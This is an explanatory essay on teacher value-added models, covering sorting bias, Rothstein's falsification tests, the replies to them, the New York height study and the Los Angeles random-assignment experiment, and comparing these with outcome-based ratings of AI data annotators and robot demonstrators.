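# What the Teacher Value-Added Debate Teaches About Rating Annotators and Demonstrators by Outcomes

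## How teachers, annotators and demonstrators are rated by outcomes

A value-added model is a statistical model that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test scores after adjusting for the students' earlier scores and other characteristics. School systems, most prominently in the United States, have used these estimates to help decide which teachers to give tenure or bonuses and which to dismiss. AI developers face a similar decision about annotators and demonstrators. Annotators label data, compare or grade model outputs, or write the criteria for grading them. Demonstrators perform a task, such as steering a robot arm or writing a model answer, so that a model can learn by imitating the recording. A manager can watch these people work or compute an outcome-based rating, a score based only on the results credited to each person.

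Results are an uncertain guide to skill when people work under different conditions. One teacher has a class that was already ahead in September, one annotator gets a batch of easy questions, and one demonstrator uses a robot whose video feed lags. Non-random assignment of this kind is called sorting. The manager wants to know how the same students would have done with another teacher. The National Academies' *Analytic Issues*, a chapter of a workshop report on value-added methods, describes the target as the expected results of teacher A's students had teacher B taught them, and vice versa. Nobody can observe that directly. With random assignment and enough students, a plain comparison of averages would estimate it, but schools rarely assign classes at random, sometimes for good reasons, such as matching a child to a teaching style.

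### The value-added equation

Value-added models replace random assignment with statistical adjustment. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, a review of the research, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{ij,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{ijt} + \beta_3 S_{ijt} + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the test score of student $i$, who has teacher $j$ in year $t$, and $Y_{ij,t-1}$ is the same student's score a year earlier. $X$ stands for student characteristics in school records, such as eligibility for free lunch, language status, special-education status and a recent change of school. $S$ stands for characteristics of the class and the school, often just class averages of $X$. The term $\gamma_j$ is the teacher's value-added, one number per teacher. The error term $\varepsilon$ covers everything else,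 including illness on the test day and lucky guesses.

The earlier score is the most important control. It is used to account for everything that affected the student before September, from family to past teachers, on the assumption that it already reflects those influences. Its coefficient $\beta_1$ is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a student who was 10 points ahead last year should be 6 to 8 points ahead this year. Some analysts fix the coefficient at 1, which turns the equation into a model of score gains.

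Economists know that the assumption behind the earlier score is too simple. For example, parents may hire a tutor when their child gets a weak teacher, and the tutor's work then counts toward the teacher's rating. Direct tests have rejected the conditions under which the equation would follow from a full theory of how children learn. Koedel and colleagues point out that whether the ratings still contain useful information about teachers is an empirical question. The usual data are also limited. *Methodological issues in value-added modeling* (Levy, Brunner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 370 studies from 26 countries and found that 85 percent adjusted for earlier achievement, but only 2 percent included anything about a student's personality or feelings.

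The simplest value-added model that Levy and colleagues describe predicts each student's score from the earlier score alone, and rates a teacher by the average gap between students' actual and expected scores. As an invented example, suppose that across a district the expected score on a 100-point test is 20 plus 0.7 times last year's score, and that two teachers have three students each.

| | Last year | Expected this year | Actual this year | Gaps | Rating |
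|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 70, 80, 90 | 69, 76, 83 | 70, 78, 80 | +1, +2, −3 | 0 |
| Teacher B | 40, 50, 60 | 48, 55, 62 | 52, 58, 67 | +4, +3, +5 | +4 |

Teacher A's class has an average raw score of 76 this year and Teacher B's class has 59, but B's value-added rating is 4 points higher than A's.

If B's third student had been ill and scored 55 instead of 67, B's rating would have fallen from 4 to zero, the same as A's. Because one student can change a small class's rating this much, analysts often apply shrinkage, which pulls imprecise ratings toward the average. If all three of B's students had attended a free tutoring program that raised each score by 4 points, B would be an average teacher with a good rating, and adding more tutored students would not correct it. The ratings also depend on the model. A model of simple gains would put the teachers 13 points apart instead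 of 4, because B's students rose by 9 points on average and A's fell by 4. Real ratings are also sensitive to the choice of model. Levy and colleagues cite a comparison of five models in which up to 14 percent of teachers moved by three or more tenths of the ranking.

### From Tennessee to Race to the Top

The economist Eric Hanushek brought the term "value-added" into education in 1971. A 1992 Tennessee law required yearly value-added estimates of the effects of teachers, schools and districts, which the state bought from the University of Tennessee, where William Sanders had developed the model (Potts, *Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System*, 2013). A 2010 law added the estimates to teachers' annual evaluations, where they made up 35 percent of the rating in tested subjects (SCORE, *What Teachers Say About TVAAS*, 2016). By then the federal government was encouraging other states to do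 the same through Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant competition. A state could not enter if its laws prevented officials from linking student scores to teachers, and it earned points for making student growth "a significant factor" in evaluations and for using the evaluations in decisions on pay, tenure and removal (U.S. Department of Education, *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary*, 2009). The number of states that required data on student growth in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015 (Education Week, 2019). But the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 barred future education secretaries from trying to influence how states evaluate teachers (Chalkbeat, *No thanks, Obama*, 2019), and by 2022 the number of states with the requirement had fallen to 30 (NCTQ, *As Student Test Scores Show Steep Declines and Widening Opportunity Gaps*, 2022). Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues,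 in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2025), found that the state reforms had no effect on achievement on average, and could rule out gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations. Wyckoff, in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (2026), counts Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, DC as exceptions and mostly blames implementation for the results elsewhere. Both findings concern whole evaluation systems, of which value-added was only one part, so they don't establish whether the value-added ratings were accurate.

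### Three outcomes for annotators and demonstrators

Developers have no single equivalent of the yearly exam for rating an annotator's labels or a demonstrator's recordings, but they can use three outcomes: agreement with an answer they trust, the estimated effect of a person's data on a model, and the performance of a finished model.

Agreement is the most direct measure of an annotator's work. A company can mix test questions with known answers into ordinary work and count how many an annotator gets right. It can also compare each annotator's answers with those of an expert or other annotators. This suits tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it suits preference work less well. In preference work, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one, and the developer trains a language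 model on many such choices. Often no true label exists because careful people legitimately differ.

Liu and colleagues model each label as either a coin flip or a careful judgment, and treat a careful judgment as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under this model, if 95 percent of people prefer the first answer, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree about 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If only 60 percent prefer it, they agree 52 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Two equally careful annotators could therefore get very different scores if one had clear-cut questions and the other had contested ones. How divided people are over a question affects an annotator's score much as students' scores from the previous year affect a teacher's results.

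The second outcome is an estimate of what a person's data do for a model. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, train a small model on a sample of each annotator's labels. They then score each small model on a validation set, a collection of examples with trusted labels, using a quick calculation that predicts how accurate the model would be on the target task after further training. Starting from equal weights, annotator $s$ receives a weight proportional to

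$$e^{T_s/\tau}$$

where $T_s$ is the score of that annotator's small model and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights respond to it. The authors set $\tau$ to 1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of annotators. With four annotators $\tau$ is one half, and a score 0.1 higher than a colleague's brings about 22 percent more weight when the developer trains the final model. Other methods work at the level of single examples, among them influence functions, which approximate how a trained model's performance would change if one example counted for more or less.

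The third outcome is the performance of the finished model. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, asked 20 novices to demonstrate grasping tasks for a robot arm. For each person and task, they trained a separate policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) on 30 demonstrations and ran it 10 times on the real robot. The score was the share of successful runs. An earlier simulation had given them reason to test the policies rather than only check whether each demonstration worked. Every scripted demonstration in it completed its task, but when the path, angle of contact or timing varied from one demonstration to the next, the resulting policies succeeded 70 percentage points less often on average. Scores based on only 10 runs are imprecise, though. For a policy that truly succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

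Training one model per person is practical when 30 demonstrations are enough. But large language models learn from a mixture of many annotators' work, and developers judge them on dozens of measures, often long after the labeling. Liu and colleagues therefore call such a model's performance "an aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one annotator's effort.

| In the classroom | Agreement with a trusted answer | Estimated effect on a model | Performance of the finished model |
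|---|---|---|---|
| Student | The item to label | A small model trained on one person's labels | The policy trained on one person's demonstrations |
| Earlier score | How hard or disputed the item is | The model's starting point before those labels | The policy's starting point before training |
| Test | A match with the known answer, the expert or the majority | The validation set | Repeated runs of the robot |

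Unlike schools, developers can give every annotator or demonstrator an identical student by starting each model from the same point. This is close to the comparison that the National Academies chapter describes, which no school can make. Earlier scores then no longer make the ratings unfair, but differences in working conditions, the $S$ in the value-added equation, still do.

Those conditions matter a great deal for robot demonstrators. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, timed operators who picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when operators controlled every body part with the hand controllers, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and a headset steered the base and head. Lagging video makes operators overshoot and correct themselves, and trained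 policies learn the wasted motion. When demonstrations contained detours, the policies retained about 90 percent of the extra path length. When the team ran policies on a robot with miscalibrated joints, all 30 trials failed, which no demonstrator could have prevented.

The operator's display also matters. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) starts from the point that operators respond to the cues on their screen. If the policy's sensors lack those cues, actions that were consistent given what the operator saw can seem inconsistent in the data the policy learns from. Sun and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving the novices they compared the same headset, robot, tasks and number of demonstrations. A company with several sites and generations of equipment would have to adjust for the differences or rate people only against others on the same setup.

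### Four questions about a rating

Koedel and colleagues name bias and instability as the most prominent criticisms of value-added ratings. Acting on the ratings also raises the questions of whether they predict the later outcomes that matter and whether they still measure the same thing when rewards depend on them. A rating can do well on one of these four criteria and badly on another.

Bias is error that does not shrink as more data come in. In an example from the National Academies chapter, admission to something parents want depends on the fourth-grade test, and parents in well-off schools pay for private coaching before it. Those schools then look more effective than they are. If the coaching stops the next year, the same children fall short of what their inflated fourth-grade scores predict, and their fifth-grade teachers look worse than they are. An annotator who always receives clear-cut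 questions is overrated because of the same kind of error, and collecting more ratings on such questions will not remove it.

A rating is stable if a person would get a similar one next year, or on the next batch of work. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. A stable rating can still be biased. If a principal gives the same teacher the coached children every year, the teacher's rating will be wrong in the same way each time. Ratings can also change because people's performance changes. The Maniformer team followed six operators who went from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks, so a rating from the first week would have been a poor predictor of performance in the seventh.

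Even an unbiased and stable rating might measure something of little lasting value. Parents and school boards care about a year-end test score mainly for what it implies about a child's later education and earnings. Developers have a similar concern, because the validation set may differ from actual use. Nguyen and Nguyen assume that their validation examples come from the same distribution as the target task, so an annotator whose labels help only with cases missing from the validation set would get no credit for them.

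The last question is whether the rating still works once pay or a job depends on it. Gaming means raising one's rating without improving the work it should measure. An annotator might learn to recognize the test questions and take care only on those, or might choose whatever answer the majority seems likely to give. Liu and colleagues point out that careful labeling takes effort from the annotator, while the company cannot see the quality of each label. A study without stakes cannot show how people will act when their pay or job depends on the rating, and if ratings rise after stakes are added, the reason is unclear. Taylor (2026), in *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules*, found that teachers' value-added went up as soon as Tennessee began its new evaluations in the 2011–12 school year, and went up twice as much among teachers who still had to earn tenure. Better teaching would produce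 that pattern, but so could some forms of gaming, and telling them apart takes evidence from outside the rating.

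## Falsification tests: effects that cannot exist

Bias is hard to detect from ratings alone, because a biased rating can be as stable as an accurate one. A falsification test checks for bias by looking for an effect that cannot exist. If a value-added model estimates that teachers have an "effect" on something they could not have changed, some of its estimated effects on their students' scores may be spurious too. Economists have tested two such outcomes, the scores students earned before they met the teacher and the students' height.

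### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2008; published in a journal in 2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein tested whether three common value-added models adequately adjust for the non-random assignment of students to teachers. The test relies on the fact that a fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what a student learned in fourth grade. Suppose the students who will have Teacher A in fifth grade gained more in fourth grade than the students at the same school who will have Teacher B. If the difference is too large to be chance, the school did not form the two classes at random.

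The gain-score model rates teachers by how much their students' scores have grown since last year's test:

$$Y_{it} - Y_{i,t-1} = \alpha + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The symbols are those of the standard value-added equation, with $\alpha$ as the constant. The ratings are unbiased only if a student's assignment to a class is unrelated to the other influences on that year's gain.

The lagged-score model is the standard equation with last year's score as the only control. Under this model, schools may sort students by that score, but among students with the same score, assignment to teachers must be unrelated to anything else that affects this year's result.

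The student-fixed-effects model follows each student over several years and adds a term $\mu_i$ for that student's usual rate of growth:

$$Y_{it} - Y_{i,t-1} = \alpha + \mu_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Because the model accounts for any permanent difference in growth, a school can now separate fast and slow learners into different classes without biasing the estimates. The estimates can still be biased if the school reacts to how a student happened to do last year, for example by giving a child who had a bad year to a teacher with a good reputation.

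To test the gain-score model, Rothstein used records of 60,740 North Carolina students who were in fifth grade in 2001, in 3,040 classrooms at 868 schools. Rothstein regressed each student's fourth-grade gain on indicators for the student's fifth-grade teacher and school, so the regression compared only teachers at the same school. Classes of about 20 students differ somewhat by luck, so Rothstein subtracted the variation that luck would produce. If the model's assumption held, the remaining spread between teachers would be close to zero.

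The spread of fifth-grade teachers' apparent effects on their students' fourth-grade gains, which they could not have caused, was 0.08 standard deviations of student scores in both math and reading. For fifth-grade gains, which the teachers could affect, the same method gave a spread of 0.15 in math and 0.11 in reading. The impossible effects were about half as large as the real-year effects in math and three-quarters as large in reading. An innocent explanation is that some fifth-grade teachers inherit whole classes from an excellent fourth-grade colleague. Rothstein checked this by adding the fourth-grade teacher to the regression and dropping students who had changed schools, and the impossible effects grew slightly, to 0.09 in math and 0.11 in reading. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, later rebuilt the sample from the same records and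 got almost identical figures.

### Mean reversion and unearned credit

Sorting students on past gains does harm because past gains are related to future ones. In North Carolina, the correlation between the unexplained parts of a student's fourth-grade and fifth-grade gains was about −0.38 in the gain-score model, a pattern statisticians call mean reversion. Rothstein (2009) writes in *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* that a child whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average.

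An invented example shows how luck on a test turns into credit or blame for a teacher. Two students have the same true ability and should score 50, 60 and 70 at the end of third, fourth and fifth grade. On the fourth-grade test, one is lucky and scores 65, and the other is unlucky and scores 55. In fifth grade both score 70.

| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade | Fourth-grade gain | Fifth-grade gain |
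|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky student | 50 | 65 | 70 | 15 | 5 |
| Unlucky student | 50 | 55 | 70 | 5 | 15 |

If the principal fills Teacher A's class with students like the first and Teacher B's with students like the second, B's gain-score rating will be 10 points higher than A's, even though they taught equally well. The lagged-score model reduces this gap because it predicts smaller gains for students who start with higher scores. With a coefficient of 0.7 on the earlier score, B would still be rated 7 points higher.

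Rothstein found that the correlation between successive reading gains stayed negative even after he corrected for measurement error, so luck on the test day explains only part of the negative correlation. Students may also forget some of what they learned in an unusually good year, or their families may help them less afterward.

The lagged-score model also failed its test. Rothstein compared students with the same fourth-grade score and checked whether their fifth-grade teacher assignments predicted their third-grade scores. The assignments would not predict those scores if the school had assigned such students at random. The unexplained parts of a student's results in successive years still had correlations of −0.21 in math and −0.19 in reading, so controlling for the previous year's score had not removed mean reversion.

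The student-fixed-effects model needs a less direct test. If a school assigns students to classes by their permanent growth rates, fifth-grade teachers will appear to affect earlier gains even if the model is right, because a student's later class is evidence of the student's growth rate. But since that rate is permanent, a teacher who later receives the fast learners should appear to raise their third-grade and fourth-grade gains equally, or at least in a fixed proportion. Rothstein compared the two sets of apparent effects for 23,415 students who had complete records and stayed at one school. The model failed the test in both subjects. The statistic for the mismatch was 2,136 in math and 2,174 in reading, above the 5 percent critical value of 1,684.

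None of these tests measures how wrong the ratings are, but the North Carolina math figures allow a rough calculation for the gain-score model. A class one standard deviation above the others in its school on the impossible effects had gained 0.08 more in fourth grade. At a reversion rate of 0.4, its students would gain about 0.03 less in fifth grade, a fifth of the 0.15 spread in the ratings. Sorting on score levels can add to this, because students with high scores in fourth grade tend to gain less in fifth. In reading the correlation was −0.52.

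Rothstein tried to estimate the bias properly in his 2009 article, and found that it depends on what principals know. If they assign students using only information the researcher also has, the most common models have important bias, but models with a fuller set of controls have almost none. If principals and parents also use information the researcher lacks, even the best practical model may be substantially biased. Principals have a lot of information that predicts students' gains. The fourth-grade reading score alone predicted 28 percent of the variation in fifth-grade reading gains within a school. Adding older scores, math scores and 28 other items in the records, such as parental education and time spent on homework, raised this to 40 percent.

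### What a failed test proves

Rothstein concluded that policies built on these models would reward and punish the wrong teachers. Three replies dispute different steps in the argument.

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, deny that a failed test implies a biased rating. They concentrate on the lagged-score model. Let $T_{it}$ equal 1 if student $i$ has a certain teacher in year $t$ and 0 otherwise. The teacher's rating is biased if

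$$\operatorname{cov}(T_{it},\, \varepsilon_{it} \mid Y_{i,t-1}) \neq 0,$$

which means that, after a linear adjustment for last year's score, having this teacher goes along with other influences on this year's score. The model fails Rothstein's test if

$$\operatorname{cov}(T_{it},\, Y_{i,t-2} \mid Y_{i,t-1}) \neq 0,$$

which means that having this teacher goes along with the score from two years ago. The two conditions look alike, but either can hold without the other.

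For example, state test results often arrive in the fall, after schools have assigned students to classes. A principal planning fifth-grade classes in the summer may have to use third-grade scores. Students with the same fourth-grade score but different third-grade scores will then tend to get different teachers, and the model will fail the falsification test. The ratings are still unbiased if third-grade learning affects fifth-grade results only through the fourth-grade score, which the model already includes. The same applies when a school keeps groups of classmates together from one year to the next.

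Goldhaber and Chaplin simulated 200 schools, each with four fifth-grade teachers and 20 students per teacher, and varied how the schools formed classes. They set the true teacher effects themselves, so they could check directly for bias. The model fails the test when the statistic is above 1.11. The last column shows the correlation between estimated and true teacher effects, adjusted for estimation error.

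| Basis for forming fifth-grade classes | Real bias | Test statistic | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade and third-grade scores | None | 8.34 (fails) | 0.99 |
| Fourth-grade score and previous teacher | None | 8.91 (fails) | 1.00 |
| Fourth-grade score only | None | 1.27 (fails) | 1.00 |
| Previous teacher only, with fifth-grade teachers then assigned to classes at random | None | 2.01 (fails) | 0.97 |
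| Fourth-grade score, with mean reversion | Slight | 1.18 (fails) | 0.99 |
| A hidden trait that affects fifth-grade scores but not earlier ones | Large | 1.00 (passes) | 0.60 |

The model's oddest failure comes when students are sorted only by fourth-grade score, since it controls for that score. It fails because this control is linear. Differences in quality among fourth-grade teachers make the relationship between third-grade and fourth-grade scores nonlinear, and the cutoffs between classes do the same to the relationship between fourth-grade scores and teacher assignment. A linear control doesn't remove the nonlinear parts, which can be correlated with each other. When Goldhaber and Chaplin set the effects of earlier teachers to zero, the model passed the test.

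The size of an impossible effect is also a poor guide to the size of the bias. In the simulation with sorting on third-grade scores, the estimated impossible effects had a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary ratings, which had no bias. The hidden trait produced the opposite result, a badly biased rating that passed the test. For example, a family might hire its first tutor in fifth grade and also lobby for a particular teacher, and the child's earlier scores would not reflect this.

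The North Carolina data support only part of this defense. Goldhaber and Chaplin's harmless cases require last year's score to capture everything relevant from earlier years. Their presentation leaves out measurement error, but Rothstein estimated that 14 percent of the variance in the state's fourth-grade and fifth-grade reading scores was noise that would not recur on a retest a week later. When Rothstein predicted fifth-grade reading scores, the third-grade score still had a coefficient of 0.25 after he controlled for the fourth-grade score. A school that sorts on third-grade scores will therefore bias a model that stops at fourth grade, at least a little. Adding the older scores to the model removes that bias. The simulations also don't apply to the gain-score model, which doesn't control for last year's score and so is more exposed to mean reversion.

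Rothstein had not claimed that the test was conclusive, and Goldhaber and Chaplin quote a personal communication in which he called it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. He argued in print that a failed test combined with negatively correlated errors strongly suggests bias. Goldhaber and Chaplin accept that there is probably some bias in such cases, but it was small in their simulations. Even when they made the mean reversion and the teacher effects far stronger than in real data, the correlation between estimated and true effects stayed at 0.93 or above.

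Kinsler also points out that the statistics behind Rothstein's test assume large samples. The test of the student-fixed-effects model used only students who had stayed at one school, which left an average of 11 per teacher. Kinsler simulated data in which the model's assumption held and data in which schools broke it by sorting students on last year's luck, then counted how often the test rejected the model. A good test would reject the model about 5 percent of the time when the assumption holds and nearly always when it does not.

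| Students per teacher | Failures when the assumption holds | Failures when schools break it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 49% | 47% |
| 50 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |

At every sample size the two rates are almost the same. With 10 students per teacher the model nearly always fails, and with 100 it nearly always passes, whatever the schools did. It passes in the large samples because the test allows apparent effects in different years to differ by a fixed proportion. The proportion is fitted to the data, so an absurd value, such as 25 to 1, can make two very different sets of effects look consistent. So the failure of the student-fixed-effects model in North Carolina is almost no evidence about how schools there assign students.

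Kinsler's alternative test estimates the model twice, once with next year's teachers and once without them, and checks whether including them improves the fit more than chance would. In simulations it rejected a correct model 4 to 6 percent of the time and detected every violation. On the North Carolina records it still rejected the student-fixed-effects model in both subjects. But that model assumes that a teacher's effect on a student lasts for years without fading, and several studies, including Rothstein's own, have found that it fades quickly. When Kinsler assumed that 35 percent of the effect carries over each year, the test no longer rejected the model, with p-values of 0.87 in math and 0.99 in reading.

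The pass also assumes that the unexplained part of scores varies about equally for all students. When Kinsler dropped this assumption and used standard corrections for unequal variation, the model failed again, with p-values close to zero. Kinsler distrusts those corrections because in simulations with small classes they reject correct models far too often. That is a good reason, but the result for the same students still depends on technical choices that the data cannot settle. A p-value of 0.99 is also higher than chance usually gives, so the assumed pattern of variation may not be quite right either.

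The gain-score test has a milder version of the sample-size problem. In Rothstein's simulations with 20 students per teacher, correct models failed the test 8 or 9 percent of the time instead of 5, and in one of Kinsler's variations they failed 25 percent of the time. This makes Rothstein's p-values for the impossible effects, 0.016 in math and 0.002 in reading, weaker evidence than they appear. Still, Horvath's analysis of North Carolina schools found more direct evidence that more than half of them sorted students on past achievement.

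The reply to Rothstein that matters most for practice is that more years of data can reduce sorting bias. Rothstein's data had one class per teacher. In *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, Koedel and Betts (2011) agree that ratings from a single year can be severely biased. But when they used a more complex model and followed teachers over several years, the sorting bias was no longer statistically significant. A teacher whose students are coming off a lucky year may next get students coming off an unlucky one, and the two errors partly cancel. A novice's first year or two of data may therefore not be enough for a reliable judgment.

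Averaging helps only with sorting that changes from year to year, and Horvath found that about 40 percent of North Carolina schools persistently matched similar students to the same teachers. A statistically insignificant result also does not rule out some bias, particularly for individual teachers in schools like these.

If the sample is large enough and the model handles fade-out sensibly, a failed test is evidence that students with different histories went to different teachers in ways the model's controls do not fully capture. It does not show that the ratings are biased, or by how much, because the uncaptured differences bias the ratings only if they also affect this year's scores. Kinsler's results suggest that these differences may matter little. With 20 students per teacher, the correlation between estimated and true teacher effects was 0.61 when schools sorted students in a way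 the model allowed, and 0.57 when they sorted them in a way it did not. Both correlations are low, and having only 20 students per teacher reduced accuracy much more than the sorting did. Experiments and studies of staff changes can test whether this holds in real schools, but Rothstein and the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff have disagreed about the evidence from staff changes.

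### Teacher "effects" on height

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) examines students' height, an outcome that no teacher could plausibly change. New York City schools measure height in an annual fitness assessment, usually through the physical education teacher. The city also links students to their math and English teachers, and its education department had used the same achievement records to compute value-added ratings. The data covered more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders between 2007 and 2010, and the height analysis included about 4,300 fourth-grade teachers and 3,700 fifth-grade teachers.

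"Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height: A Cautionary Tale" applied an ordinary value-added model to students' height instead of their test scores. The model controlled for the previous year's height, age, sex, race, language and special-education status, free-lunch participation and the number of days between measurements. In fourth grade, the standard deviation of teacher "effects" on height was 0.22 standard deviations of student height, compared with 0.29 for math and 0.26 for English. A teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add about two-thirds of an inch to each student's height, while the average student grew only 2.5 inches between fourth and fifth grade.

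Differences between schools explained part of the spread for height, since one school's scale or staff might produce taller readings than another's. When the model compared only teachers within the same school, the spread for height fell to 0.16 or 0.17, but the spreads for math and English fell by similar proportions. Bitler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a national survey in which trained assessors measured children in kindergarten and again in first grade, so careless measurement was not the whole explanation either.

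Sorting was the worrying possibility, because ratings based on test scores would be biased too if taller or faster-growing children went to certain teachers for reasons that also affected their learning. Bitler and colleagues tested whether classrooms in the same school differed in the previous year's math scores and heights. Math scores differed systematically in more than 60 percent of schools, but heights did in only 10 or 11 percent, where chance alone would give 5 percent. The researchers then compared each teacher's effect on height with the same teacher's effect on achievement, and most of the correlations were smaller than 0.05. The exceptions were correlations of 0.20 and 0.09 with math in one version of the model, which they could not explain.

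Bitler and colleagues attribute the height effects mostly to noise, not to sorting. The clearest evidence came from following teachers over time. A teacher who regularly received fast-growing children would have a positive "effect" on height year after year. But the correlation between a teacher's height effects in consecutive years was between −0.17 and zero, depending on the model and the grade, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for math.

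The luck of which students were in a small group doesn't fully explain this noise. To see how much spread this luck would create, Bitler and colleagues randomly reassigned the real students to teachers 499 times and reran the model each time. The average spread for height was 0.05, and in fourth grade 95 percent of the results were below 0.06. The actual spread was about four times as large as the average. Something was shifting the measured heights of whole classes in a given year, without following the teacher to the next class. Measuring a class carelessly on one day would have that effect, and a barking dog outside the room on the day of a math test could do the same to scores.

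A common value-added model cannot separate such a classroom shock from the work of the teacher. The difference shows in the formula for shrinking imprecise ratings. In the simpler version, the analyst multiplies teacher $j$'s raw rating by

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_j}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between teachers, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between students of the same teacher, and $n_j$ is the number of students. This corrects for small classes, but any shock that hits a whole class counts as part of $\sigma_u^2$. A more careful version gives the shocks their own variance, $\sigma_v^2$:

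$$\lambda_j = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_j}$$

Analysts can separate $\sigma_u^2$ from $\sigma_v^2$ by measuring how strongly a teacher's results in one year correlate with that teacher's results in the next. They attribute only the part that recurs to the teacher.

In an invented example, classes have 20 students, the variance between students is 0.36, and the variance between classes is 0.04, all of it from one-year shocks. The simpler formula treats the 0.04 as differences between teachers and gives a multiplier of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36/20), or about 0.69. A teacher whose class was 0.3 standard deviations taller than predicted would get a height rating of 0.21. Because no differences between teachers recur from year to year, the more careful formula gives a multiplier of zero, so every teacher's height rating is zero.

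Bitler and colleagues found the same contrast in the real data. In the models that separated out classroom shocks, the spread of height effects fell to zero. A variant that lets teachers' effectiveness drift over time gave spreads of 0.06 in fourth grade and 0.03 in fifth, no more than random reassignment had produced. The spreads for math and English shrank from a range of 0.21 to 0.34 to a range of 0.09 to 0.20. Much of the apparent difference between teachers in the simpler models was therefore either noise or a real but temporary change in a teacher's performance.

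Height is a much weaker test of bias than of noise. Schools sort students by past achievement and hardly at all by height, so a model could pass the height test and still fail to correct for the sorting that worried Rothstein. Bitler and colleagues say they cannot rule out sorting on characteristics missing from their data.

The models that passed need several years of classes for at least some teachers, and they treat any change that does not last as error, even a real improvement or a bad year due to illness. Administrators usually want to know how a teacher did this year, and according to Bitler and colleagues, evaluation systems rarely use these models. Pooling whatever years are available in the simpler model does not eliminate the false effects. The New York analysis pooled up to four years per teacher, but the average teacher appeared in only two, and the height effects were still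 large.

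## Random assignment and staff changes: do ratings predict results?

Falsification tests can reveal sorting, but not how wrong it makes the ratings. To measure that, economists look at what happens when teachers get different students. They first estimate ratings from ordinary years, in which schools assigned students in the usual way. Then they create or find a situation in which a teacher's new students have nothing to do with the teacher's rating, and compare the students' actual scores with the predicted ones:

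$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \lambda\,\hat{\gamma}_j + \zeta_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the end-of-year score of student $i$ with teacher $j$, $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the teacher's rating from other years, and $\zeta_{ij}$ covers everything else. The test estimates the slope $\lambda$. Suppose two teachers' ratings differ by 0.2 standard deviations of student scores. If the slope is 1, their new classes will end the year 0.2 apart on average. If it is 0.5, they will end 0.1 apart, and half of the predicted difference was never due to the teachers. A slope above 1 means the real differences are larger than the differences in ratings. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, call $1 - \lambda$ the forecast bias.

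Like sorting, noise lowers the slope, so researchers shrink the ratings before they run the test. A slope of 1 is then evidence both that the adjustment for students works on average and that the shrinkage is about right.

### Two experiments

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, tested whether teachers' ratings predicted results in Los Angeles elementary schools, using an experiment that began as a study of a certificate for experienced teachers. Each principal drew up class lists for two teachers in the same grade, and had to be equally satisfied if the teachers traded lists. The district's central office then decided at random whether to trade them. The analysis covered 78 pairs of classrooms and 3,194 students in grades 2 to 5 during the 2003–04 and 2004–05 school years. The teachers' ratings came from the previous four years.

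Kane and Staiger regressed the difference between paired classes' average scores on the difference between their teachers' ratings. The slope was 0.85 in math and 0.99 in English when the ratings adjusted for earlier scores, student characteristics and class averages. Even perfect ratings might have given a slope a little below 1, because 15 percent of the students had changed teachers by the spring and the analysis still counted them with the teacher on the original list. Principals withdrew another 19 pairs on the day of the lottery. The office had traded the lists in 10 of those pairs and not in the other 9, so the lottery's outcome probably didn't cause the withdrawals.

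The same experiment shows what the adjustments do. When Kane and Staiger rated teachers by their students' unadjusted average scores, the slopes fell to 0.51 and 0.42, so about half of the apparent differences between teachers disappeared. When they compared each student only with the same student's scores in other years, the slopes were 1.86 and 2.14, so the ratings understated the real differences by about half. Simple gain scores, the kind of model that failed Rothstein's falsification test in North Carolina, had slopes of 0.79 and 0.77. Neither slope differed significantly from 1, but the margins of error were about 0.4 and 0.5.

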